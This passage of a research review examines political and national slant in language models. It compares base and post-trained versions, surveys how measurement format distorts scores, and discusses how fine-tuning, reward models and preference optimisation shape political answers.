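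The slant was strongest against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78), so it is partly a slant against Western-aligned countries. It was just as strong on everyday disputes over trade, borders and fishing waters as on charged topics such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers have the most reason to shape the answers, so the study may understate the slant on those subjects.

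All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. In total, six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's side, meaning China or the West. A model can shift this way without favouring its developer's own country. In English, the chat version of the French model Mistral was unfavourable to France as well, at −1.46.

Six out of seven is limited evidence, because a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time if each shift were equally likely to go either way. With seven models, only a unanimous result could pass the usual 5% threshold on this test. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but that result depends on GLM, whose base model is suspect. Repeating the calculation on the paper's figures without GLM gives p ≈ 0.07. The shift in Qwen is well established, but the general rule about developers is still tentative.

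### Two exceptions and a possible case of masking

Yi is the one model that moved against its developer's side, but the direction of its shift depends on how its answers are measured. Yi's chat version often begins an answer with an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so measuring only the probability of a bare "A" or "B" misses most of its answers. By that measure, Yi appeared to move towards China. When Bladon and Bent supplied the bracket themselves, it moved away from China.

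GLM is the exception because of its base model, which was clearly unfavourable to China and had much stronger preferences between countries than any other base model. Post-training weakened those preferences, whereas it strengthened them in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained its published "base" model on example conversations, which would mean it is not a true base model.

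If GLM's base and chat models do form a pair, it is the only one of the four compared in which post-training had a clear slant to mask or override. A further result points to masking. When Bladon and Bent let GLM's chat version write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score went from −0.10 to −2.47, back toward the base model's. When they replaced the reasoning with a fixed, neutral text, the score was only −0.32. They suggest that post-training changed GLM's immediate answer but not the preference that appears when it reasons.

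Gemma's result makes this harder to accept as proof. Its score fell from −1.01 to −4.65 under the same conditions, although its base model was close to neutral. Reasoning can evidently strengthen a preference that was not prominent in the base model, and it may have done so in GLM.

In Qwen, reasoning had the opposite effect, lowering the score from +2.91 to +0.84. The probabilities still favoured China, but the final choices favoured China no more often than its opponents, because the model tended to pick whichever country was named second. A user who read only those choices would not have noticed the preference. An 18-to-1 preference in a forced choice is therefore a poor estimate of the slant in a longer answer.

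### Changing the language or asking for neutrality

Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China. Mistral moved furthest, by 2.64, while Qwen moved the other way, from +2.91 to +1.92. All seven base models also moved towards China, by between 0.06 and 0.81. On average, the chat models moved 0.20 more than their base models, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Some of the effect was therefore present after pretraining, and the evidence doesn't support a general claim that Chinese prompts bring out a slant that post-training created.

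Mistral's attitude to France rose from −1.46 with English prompts to +0.45 with French prompts, the only case in which the prompt language made a model favour its developer's country. Mistral is the only French model in the study, and its English score is unreliable because the chat version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, compared with 60% in French. Part of the apparent change in attitude may be a change in how readily the model gives a permitted answer.

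Bladon and Bent also varied the language of the scenario and the language of the question separately. For Mistral, nearly all the effect came from the scenario's language. An English question about a Chinese scenario gave almost the same score as an entirely Chinese prompt. For Qwen, the scenario's language and the question's language both contributed.

In another experiment, Qwen's chat version was told to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. On the question of who acted more justifiably, its preference for China fell from +3.09 (odds of about 22 to 1) to +1.37 (about 4 to 1). On the opposite question, it fell by about a third. Averaged over both questions, a little more than half of the preference remained. An instruction in the prompt evidently reduces the slant but does not remove it, though it might if the slant were only a surface habit of phrasing.

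The models responded to the sound of a country's name, so the slant does not depend on facts about real countries either. When Bladon and Bent replaced real countries with invented ones, Qwen was most favourable to "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and least favourable to "Bretherland" (−1.03), while Mistral showed the reverse order.

Bladon and Bent concede that they cannot fully tell whether post-training created the preferences or made the multiple-choice test better at detecting preferences that the base models already had. For Qwen, they think the results favour the first explanation. They also cannot say which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any developer intended the effect.

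### Comparisons that find no consistent lean

Other comparisons of base and chat models give less clear-cut results. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences, most of them on political or other contested subjects. The base model wrote partisan completions from both sides. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The chat version gave balanced summaries for every political prompt.

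Tam argues that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may be a product of their format. A model that must agree or disagree with each statement cannot set out both sides, and its forced choices may happen to match positions scored as progressive. This argument applies well to Rozado's quizzes and to the survey questions of Aldahoul and colleagues, but less well to the study by Faulborn and colleagues, whose chat models could write freely and give neutral answers but still leaned left. Even for forced choices, most base models faced the same format without leaning left, so the format cannot be the whole explanation, and post-training must have changed something about how the models choose.

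Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed each model 60 answers that a member of the Swiss parliament gave to a voting questionnaire, then asked it to predict that member's answer to one more question rather than give its own opinion. They repeated this for 192 members and seven questions about values. They measured bias as the average probability the model assigned to "yes" minus the share of members who said yes.

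Post-training reversed some of these biases. On whether it is best for a child when one parent stays at home, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points, and the chat version underestimated it by 26.5. But the changes had no overall political direction. Only GPT-3.5 had a mainly liberal bias, and Haller and colleagues had no base version to compare it with.

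Treating a base model as a mixture of speakers offers a way to reconcile this result with the others. Sixty answers give a model so much evidence about which speaker to imitate that the weight it would otherwise give to left-leaning speakers should hardly matter. If post-training mainly changes those weights, a chat model will lean left when asked for its own view but not when predicting someone else's. The absence of an overall lean fits that account, which supports amplification. The reversal on parenting suggests that post-training also changed what some of the speakers say, but with only seven questions, the test can't show how much each kind of change contributes.

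Some political differences persist almost unchanged after post-training. Lerner and Yvon compared their perplexity results with how well the chat models translated speeches by eight political groups in the European Parliament. The worse a base model predicted a group's speeches, the worse its chat version tended to translate them, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95. A party that a base model represents poorly is therefore still at a disadvantage in the chat version, regardless of that version's answers to political questionnaires.

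### A shared leftward shift and diverging national preferences

| Comparison | Models | Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 5 base and 24 conversational models, compared as groups | 11 orientation tests | Close to random answers | Left of centre on most tests |
| Faulborn and colleagues | 4 pairs, plus 3 other chat models | 89 statements, mostly with free replies | Around zero, but dependent on wording | Mostly left of centre |
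| Aldahoul and colleagues | 3 pairs | US election survey | Mostly near the centre | Near Strong Democrats |
| Bladon and Bent | 7 pairs | Disputes between two countries | Six near neutral, one against China | Six of seven shifted towards the developer's side |

In all four comparisons, post-training changes political answers, and most base models show little slant when questioned directly. But a base model that answers poorly can look neutral, which weakens all four comparisons. The largest model tested in both base and chat versions is Llama 3.1 70B, so none of the comparisons covers the much heavier post-training that leading developers now use.

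*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports a similar contrast outside party politics, in hiring decisions, where chat models favour women and Black applicants and base models do so much less. It also cites evidence that further preference optimisation reduces explicit bias but not implicit bias, which is closer to masking than to overriding.

Ceron and colleagues report the main dissenting result on left-right slant, finding that OLMo 3's stances were already present in its base model. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Ceron and colleagues give extra weight to consistent answers, which makes a weak lean more visible, whereas Faulborn and colleagues count every usable reply equally.

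The choice of test matters for chat models as well. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models answered a Swiss voting questionnaire and agreed most with politicians on the left. On actual Swiss referendums, the models sided most with centrist parties. Post-training could therefore shift a model's answers to abstract questions far to the left without shifting its judgement of concrete proposals nearly as much.

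Qwen 2.5 7B appears in two of the comparisons. In one, post-training moved it about three points towards the Democrats on American policy questions, which left it close to Llama, from the United States, and Falcon, from Abu Dhabi. In the other, which tested disputes between countries, post-training gave it a strong preference for China, and the Chinese and American models moved apart. A cause common to all developers, such as similar training examples or a similar idea of how an assistant should sound, could explain the shared leftward shift but not preferences that differ by developer.

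The distinction is not absolute, because models can also share international stances. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts by politicians from 23 countries and found that most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. But Qwen's two shifts make it unlikely that a single explanation, in pretraining or post-training, accounts for every kind of slant.

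## Whether a neutral score shows that a base model has no preference

A base model that scores near the political centre may have no political preferences. It may also have answered incoherently, chosen whichever option came first, or given firm left-wing answers to some questions and firm right-wing answers to others. If the test missed an existing slant, post-training may have amplified that slant while appearing to create it.

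### How random answers hide a preference

Suppose that a base model favours the left-wing answer 80% of the time, but only 40% of its replies express any preference and the rest are effectively random. A test will then record left-wing answers at a rate of

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62

On a scale from −1 (always right-wing) to 1 (always left-wing), a real preference of 0.60 has shrunk to 0.24, which corresponds to 62% left-wing answers. In one run of a 62-statement test, that share is about 1.9 standard errors from an even split, so the preference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

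The base models that Rozado tested in 2024 had this problem for two reasons. Many of their replies didn't answer the question, and GPT-3.5, which was used to sort the replies, often misclassified the rest. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between Rozado's classifications and GPT-3.5's was 0.91 for the conversational models but only 0.41 for the base models. If kappa roughly equals the share of replies that GPT-3.5 classified without guessing, the same real slant would look less than half as large in a base model as in a conversational model (0.41 / 0.91 = 0.45). Any randomness in the base model's own replies would shrink the measured slant further.

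Rozado also repeated each question up to ten times until he got a usable answer, which he used GPT-3.5 to detect, so a base model's score came from whichever replies happened to look like answers. When he dropped the closing request to choose an option and changed two sampling settings, the share of unusable replies rose from 42% to 60%, and the base models had trouble finishing the tests.

### Answer position and answer compliance

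Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. Aldahoul and colleagues planned to include Mistral Nemo in their comparison of base and chat models. Its base version answered every question with "Support" when that option came first and "Oppose" when the order was reversed. Averaged over both orders, it supported every policy half the time, which would look like neutrality. The researchers dropped the model. Their other three base models gave the same answer in both orders to more than 85% of the questions.

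Testing both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for a political preference, but it may not recover the real preference. Suppose a model prefers the left-wing answer by 0.5 log-odds, enough to choose it 62% of the time without position bias, and adds 4 log-odds to whichever answer comes first. It then chooses the left-wing answer 98.9% of the time when that answer is first and 2.9% when it is second. These average to 50.9%, which almost hides the preference. Averaging the log-odds instead, (4.5 − 3.5) / 2, recovers the original 0.5. *It's the humans, not the data*, a study of disputes between countries, averages log-odds and so avoids this problem, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues count answers.

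Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US census survey, on matters such as sex, health insurance and recent childbirth. They found that the position and labels of the answer options affected the models' responses. All the models had a substantial bias linked to the option labelled "A", which was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

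When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question, whereas real respondents split almost evenly on sex but overwhelmingly answer "No" on recent childbirth. A model that spreads its answers evenly will appear to resemble whichever group of people has the most evenly divided answers, and the researchers found the same pattern in other surveys. A base model could therefore score close to voters without a party and have nothing else in common with them. Because the researchers averaged probabilities, some of the evenness may come from position bias, as in the example above.

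A base model may also rarely give a permitted answer. Answer compliance is the probability that a model gives to the permitted answers. For Mistral 7B's base version, Bladon and Bent measured a compliance of 0.0004 with English prompts, so the model would begin its reply with a permitted answer about once in 2,500 attempts. The test still produces a score, because log-odds compare only the two permitted answers. Probabilities of 0.0003 for A and 0.0001 for B give the same log-odds, 1.1, as probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, even though in the first case the score leaves out 99.96% of what the model might write.

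Low compliance can also result from formatting, as with Yi's opening bracket. GLM's chat version gave the permitted letters a probability of about 0.00000003 because it always began its reply with a line break. When Bladon and Bent supplied the line break, compliance rose above 0.9.

High compliance also does not guarantee a meaningful answer, since a model can put all its probability on the permitted options and still give answers that do not depend on the question. In the Swiss questionnaire study by Haller and colleagues, the base version of OLMo 7B predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases. This made the model look heavily biased instead of neutral, with an average error of 51 percentage points. A model that always gives the same answer can score near the center or at an extreme, depending on how the questions are worded.

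### Opposing answers that cancel out

Political scientists distinguish between voters who are moderate on most issues, voters who have no opinions, and voters whose strong opinions on different issues balance out. Aldahoul and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They report the shares of conservative answers on the 2022 US election survey.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% |
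| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% |

Qwen's base model comes closest to an even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Random answering would also give about 50%, but random answers would match across the two answer orders only about half the time, and Qwen's matched more than 85% of the time. Its central score therefore seems to come from fairly stable liberal answers to some questions and conservative answers to others.

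However, stable answers don't necessarily reflect political stances. A model that supported every proposal would be stable, but its share of conservative answers would depend only on how many of the proposals were conservative. Reversed statements, like those Faulborn and colleagues used, guard against this.

An even mixture of left-wing and right-wing speakers is harder to detect because it splits the answers to every question, just as a lack of preference would.

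| Reason for the central score | Answer compliance | When the options swap places | Answers to a single question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | High | Still evenly split | Evenly split |
| Even mixture of speakers | High | Still evenly split | Evenly split |
| Incoherent answers | Often low | Change unpredictably | Vary from run to run |
| Position bias | Can be high | Flip | Depend on the order |
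| Opposing answers that cancel out | High | Stay the same | Firmly left or firmly right |

### What a forced choice does to chat models

Chat models answer more coherently, but multiple-choice tests distort their scores too. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the political compass test, and found that 10 of them pressed the model to pick one of the four permitted answers. They then gave the test's 62 statements to 10 chat models without that pressure. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the model that picked one most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 76% of the time. Of 100 unusable replies they sampled, 63 gave arguments for both sides.

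Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it perceived a statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models to argue for a clear position in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were towards the right. The multiple-choice format had apparently made the models more likely to agree, which probably exaggerated their left-wing lean on economics.

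Forced-choice questions complicate any comparison of base and chat models. They push a chat model to take a side when it would often decline to, and the answers they get from a base model are poorly grounded. The difference between the two models' scores therefore reflects both a change in political slant and a change in how the models handle the format.

Rozado replies that a spinning arrow would not keep pointing the same way across repeated tests, different tests and different models. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. When they reworded the questions for two models, both stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side throughout. The reply is weaker for base models because their scores varied more when Rozado repeated the tests. The typical variation in a score was 18.3% of its average for base models, compared with 6.7% for conversational models.

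In the later *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues collected 156,000 responses to the same 62 statements to capture the variation between prompts. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) continues to use the political compass test. It accepts that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write, but cites Rozado's consistent results across tests. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists the reliance on abstract tests designed for people as a persistent weakness of the field. Bladon and Bent checked their forced choices against short written answers, and the two formats agreed on the direction of the preference in six of seven models. They ran that check only on chat models, so it can't confirm that the base models were neutral.

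### Tests that suit base models better

A fairer test of a base model might let it write freely. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared six base models with 20 conversational ones in four ways, three of which used free text. The first counted phrases that one US party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. For the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models' policy recommendations on 27 topics leaned left or right. For the third, it rated how positive their texts were about 290 public figures.

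The fourth method used three orientation tests. Before each question, Rozado showed the base models several neutral questions with answers to show them what to do. The base models still scored close to the centre on these tests, but they leaned mildly left on all three free-text measures. In the combined ranking, however, every base model was less slanted than the least slanted conversational model.

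Rozado's undated companion piece, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, gives figures for a similar experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated each text's sentiment towards its subject from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject of the text | Base: left / right | Gap | Chat: left / right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European parties | +0.09 / −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71 / +0.15 | 0.56 |
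| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21 / −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79 / +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18 / −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06 / −0.77 | 0.83 |

The base models favoured the left in all three rows, by between a quarter and a half as much as the chat models, which suggests that post-training amplified an existing slant. Rozado suggests that the true gap between base and chat models may be smaller than measured, because incoherent text makes any slant in a base model look weaker. Post-training might even have added nothing. But such noise should pull a rating towards zero without changing its sign, and three of the ratings did change sign. For example, texts about mainstream right-wing ideologies went from slightly negative to clearly positive. Unless incoherent text tends to read as negative, post-training must have changed the models' tone in some way.

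The free-text measures have biases of their own. Rozado notes that the Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English. A reader's comment under the European piece adds that most published policy recommendations come from campaign groups, academics and newspaper columnists, so asking a model for recommendations may itself lead it to write like left-leaning writers. The sentiment ratings are less open to these two objections, and they show the same lean.

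Haller and colleagues placed 60 worked examples before each question. Without the examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely next tokens, so the researchers could not calculate a bias. With the examples, Llama's base models gave usable answers, and their bias varied little across 50 rewordings of each question.

Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, it changed the bias by less than 9 percentage points on four of them, and the average size of the bias barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.4 points. For the smaller 8B model, the average rose from 12.8 to 28.7 points. Some biases also reversed direction. The 8B base model overestimated Swiss politicians' support for a free-market statement by 6.9 points, and its chat version underestimated it by the same amount.

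In the best-known reversal, on whether a parent should stay at home, post-training seems to have replaced a near-even guess with near-uniform disagreement, rather than overturned a conservative stance. The 70B base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55% across all questions and seldom strayed far from it. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the parenting statement, and the base model overestimated their agreement by 21 points, almost the same as the 20 points expected from a coin toss. Its chat version put agreement at only about 3%.

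The worked examples evidently taught the base model which words to answer with better than they taught it to use their political content. The 70B base model predicted individual politicians' answers correctly 54.5% of the time, less than the 61.6% achieved by always guessing the majority answer. Its chat version reached 83.9%. Examples with randomly assigned answers also made the base model about as stable as real ones did. The method therefore solves the compliance problem, but a base model that hedges can still have a preference that the method doesn't detect.

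### A base model that answers and still scores neutral

Failure to give a permitted answer cannot explain every neutral score. In Bladon and Bent's test, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the permitted answers a combined probability of 99.8%, yet its score on China was close to neutral. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from −0.34 to +0.04 log-odds, equivalent to choosing China about 42% to 51% of the time.

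Only the chat models had received an introduction acknowledging that both sides had a case, so Bladon and Bent also checked whether this explained the chat version's strong preference for China. When both versions received the same prompt, with or without the introduction, Qwen's shift was at least 3.2 log-odds.

It is also unlikely that Qwen's base model scored neutral because strong preferences for some countries cancelled out strong preferences against others. Its preferences would then vary widely from country to country, but their standard deviation was only 3.9 percentage points, against 30.3 in the chat version. The base model might still have chosen between the permitted letters regardless of the question's content, but its stable answers to US policy questions make that less likely.

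Bladon and Bent argue that the chat version's strong score proves that the test can measure a preference in the Qwen family, but it proves this only for the chat version. An even mixture of speakers for and against China would also produce the base model's neutral score.

### Which accounts remain for which models

The best explanation for Qwen's stance on China is that post-training installed it. The main alternative is that post-training amplified one side of an even mixture of views in the base model. For domestic politics, the evidence leans towards amplification, most clearly in Llama 3.1 70B, whose base model already gave liberal answers to about three-quarters of the 2022 survey questions. Among the models with a usable score, only GLM 4 could be a case of masking or overriding.

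| Model and subject | Evidence from the base model | Accounts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, disputes between countries | Neutral, with almost full compliance | Installed, or amplified from an even mixture |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3, US policy | Mostly stable answers on both sides | Amplified, or installed if the stable answers only reflect the wording |
| Llama 3.1 70B, US policy in 2022 | Already mostly liberal | Amplified |
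| Rozado's six base models, 2025 | Central on tests, mildly left in free text | Probably amplified, possibly installed |
| GLM 4 9B, disputes between countries | Clearly against China, with almost full compliance | Masked or overridden, if the published base model is a true one |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo | No usable score | All four |

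## How post-training changes political answers

Most comparisons of base and chat models test only before and after post-training, so they cannot show which step changed the model's political answers. SFT could change them through the opinions in its example conversations, or through the kind of writer that the examples teach the model to imitate. The reward model could pass on the tastes of the people who compared replies, the safety rules they followed, or associations from its own pretraining. Preference optimisation then determines how much the reward model affects the finished model.

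### Example conversations

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and measured their stances during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

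WildChat and Alpaca are two popular sets of SFT examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while a language model generated the instructions and replies in Alpaca. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the average probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01, but raised that of a reply supporting immigration by 0.15.

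These changes match the training examples. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, whereas 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Alpaca's support may have little to do with politics, since Bhatia and colleagues found it across topics and note that synthetic examples tend to be too agreeable. They attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. A developer who trains on another model's replies can therefore unintentionally copy how it handles political questions. This makes it more plausible that slants spread from ChatGPT to other models, a possibility Rozado raised, although in this case neutrality spread.

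Skewed examples could have a similar effect in OLMo, whose SFT data contains about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The examples could also shift a model's politics through their style alone, if the pretraining text links careful, informative prose with left-wing positions. Nobody has tested this effect of style directly for SFT, though an experiment with reward models tested a similar idea.

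### What reward models score highly

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic and in a similar style. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider for the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

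The raters' politics or their instructions could explain this result. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues argue in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025) that raters mostly follow guidelines from Western organisations and reward replies that avoid harm and sound inclusive. They add that safety training discourages appeals to authority or purity because such appeals seem risky. Their account is plausible, but some of their evidence is chatbots' explanations of their own answers, which are a poor guide to what happened in training.

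Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove subjective preferences by training new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of the base model Pythia and used four datasets, including one on science, one drawn from Wikipedia, and one of obvious facts and falsehoods. Political material made up less than 1% of three datasets and about 2% of the other, and the researchers removed what they found. The resulting reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

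They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements share a style, such as using fewer negations. A simple model that records only short runs of words reproduced the lean for the set of obvious facts but not for the other three, so style explains little of the result. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, reports another possibility, that the models already associated truth with certain political views and the training strengthened the association. This would be amplification, and it fits the idea that training a model to sound reliable selects a left-leaning speaker. It is still a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure that association in the base models.

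Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which gives pretraining a second way to influence the final model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a Llama-based reward model scored "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

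The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, with a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, so it existed before any post-training.

They also trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether the difference would disappear. With one set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took around 100,000 comparisons to narrow the gap substantially. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both other families. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method preserves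 more of the original model.

Llama-based models also favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so each family has a mixture, and the inherited difference between them is not one of left versus right. A difference between families also cannot explain a lean that they share. The study shows that a reward model's scores depend partly on its pretraining, even when the raters' choices are the same.

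### What preference optimisation changes

DPO works on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model, usually the model after SFT, gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The larger the setting β, the less the probabilities have to change to reduce the loss by a given amount. The loss falls when the chosen reply has gained more than the rejected one since training began.

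Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to write a reply calling for less immigration as one that sets out both sides, and raters chose the balanced reply. Training makes the balanced reply 1.5 times as likely as before and the one-sided reply half as likely. The ratio of the balanced reply's probability to the one-sided reply's therefore triples (1.5 / 0.5), and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640. The loss would fall by the same amount if both replies became less likely, with the balanced reply at half its original probability and the one-sided reply at a sixth.

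The DPO loss depends only on these ratios for the prompts in the training data. Two models with the same ratios on the training pairs have the same loss, even if one can still argue for less immigration in another setting and the other cannot. DPO can therefore lower the loss without removing the arguments, the facts behind them or the ability to imitate people who hold that view. The loss doesn't penalize losing them either, so changes to the network's parameters may weaken them by accident.

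The ideal result of RLHF is a reweighted version of the starting model, but this does not establish that preference optimisation only masks political slant. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any model is a reweighted version of any other, for a reward based on the ratio of their probabilities. They calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and "Freedom" scored highest. Mathematically, training can change answers without erasing what lies behind them, but experiments are needed to determine whether it did so in a particular model.

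Bhatia and colleagues measured how much preference optimisation moves stances in practice. They continued training their SFT models on two popular preference datasets, using DPO, PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. Their figures for one of the datasets are less uniform than that:

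| Topic | Change in support: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Change in opposition: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

A shift of 0.27 is fairly large compared with the 0.38 that SFT produced on immigration. PPO, SimPO and DPO all made the model less neutral, but in different directions, although they used the same comparisons. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO turned neutral replies into supportive ones, while DPO turned them mostly into opposing ones.

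Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally modest changes to the preference data, in which the chosen and rejected replies usually differed in tone or length and seldom in stance. To test this, they had a model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled one side as preferred. PPO still barely changed the model's support for immigration (by 0.00 when support was the preferred side and −0.02 when opposition was). DPO strongly reinforced a stance that the SFT model already tended to take, but moved the model only partway towards the opposite one. SimPO had a smaller effect. PPO probably changed the model so little because it penalises departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

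Results on OLMo also suggest that the content of the preference comparisons matters more than the training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked how strongly OLMo 3.1 32B favoured harmless options. The preference stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. A sister model went through the same stages without acquiring it, because its DPO data ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning rather than by the assistant's conduct. In the smaller OLMo 3 7B, Vo and colleagues found that the share of prompts on which the model gave a fixed answer to an arbitrary choice rose to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning. SFT caused the largest single increase, but the later stages together added almost as much.

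None of these experiments traces a left-right slant through the full training of a leading commercial model. In small open models, SFT seems to matter more than preference optimisation, though preference optimisation can cause large changes when raters consistently reward one side.

### Whether an honest and harmless model must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean is a necessary result of training models to be harmless and honest. In developers' guidelines, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, aims that match the moral concerns liberals emphasise. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives, hardly appear in the guidelines. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people who reject expert opinion on some subjects, such as climate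 change and vaccines, are more often on the right. A model that gave both sides equal weight on such subjects would be less honest, even if it looked more neutral.

On this view, researchers who treat the political lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself. Neuman and colleagues are also reluctant to call the lean a bias. They attribute it to training on democratic, rights-focused writing, and they distinguish holding a political position from treating people unfairly.

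The argument about honesty is persuasive for questions that evidence can settle, but many political questions are not like that. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' experiment in support, yet its results by topic fit the argument poorly. Their regression coefficients, added up, show that the truth-trained reward models scored left-leaning statements 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions but only 0.07 points higher on climate change, where the scientific consensus is much stronger. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 points higher on taxes. If respect for evidence were producing the lean, climate change should show one of the largest gaps in favour of left-leaning statements.

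Harmlessness has a similar difficulty, because both sides of a dispute usually claim to prevent harm. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, quotes an Alibaba model's answer that the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. A developer could ask the model to consider those harms too without making it less harmless.

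Hagendorff also concedes that a different kind of alignment might give weight to community, authority and sacredness, and says that current practice does not consider these values. The lean therefore results from present guidelines, which developers could rewrite. Hagendorff would answer that some of the rewritten guidelines would be morally worse. That is a reasonable argument about what developers ought to do, but they could still choose otherwise.

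### How far developers have moved the lean

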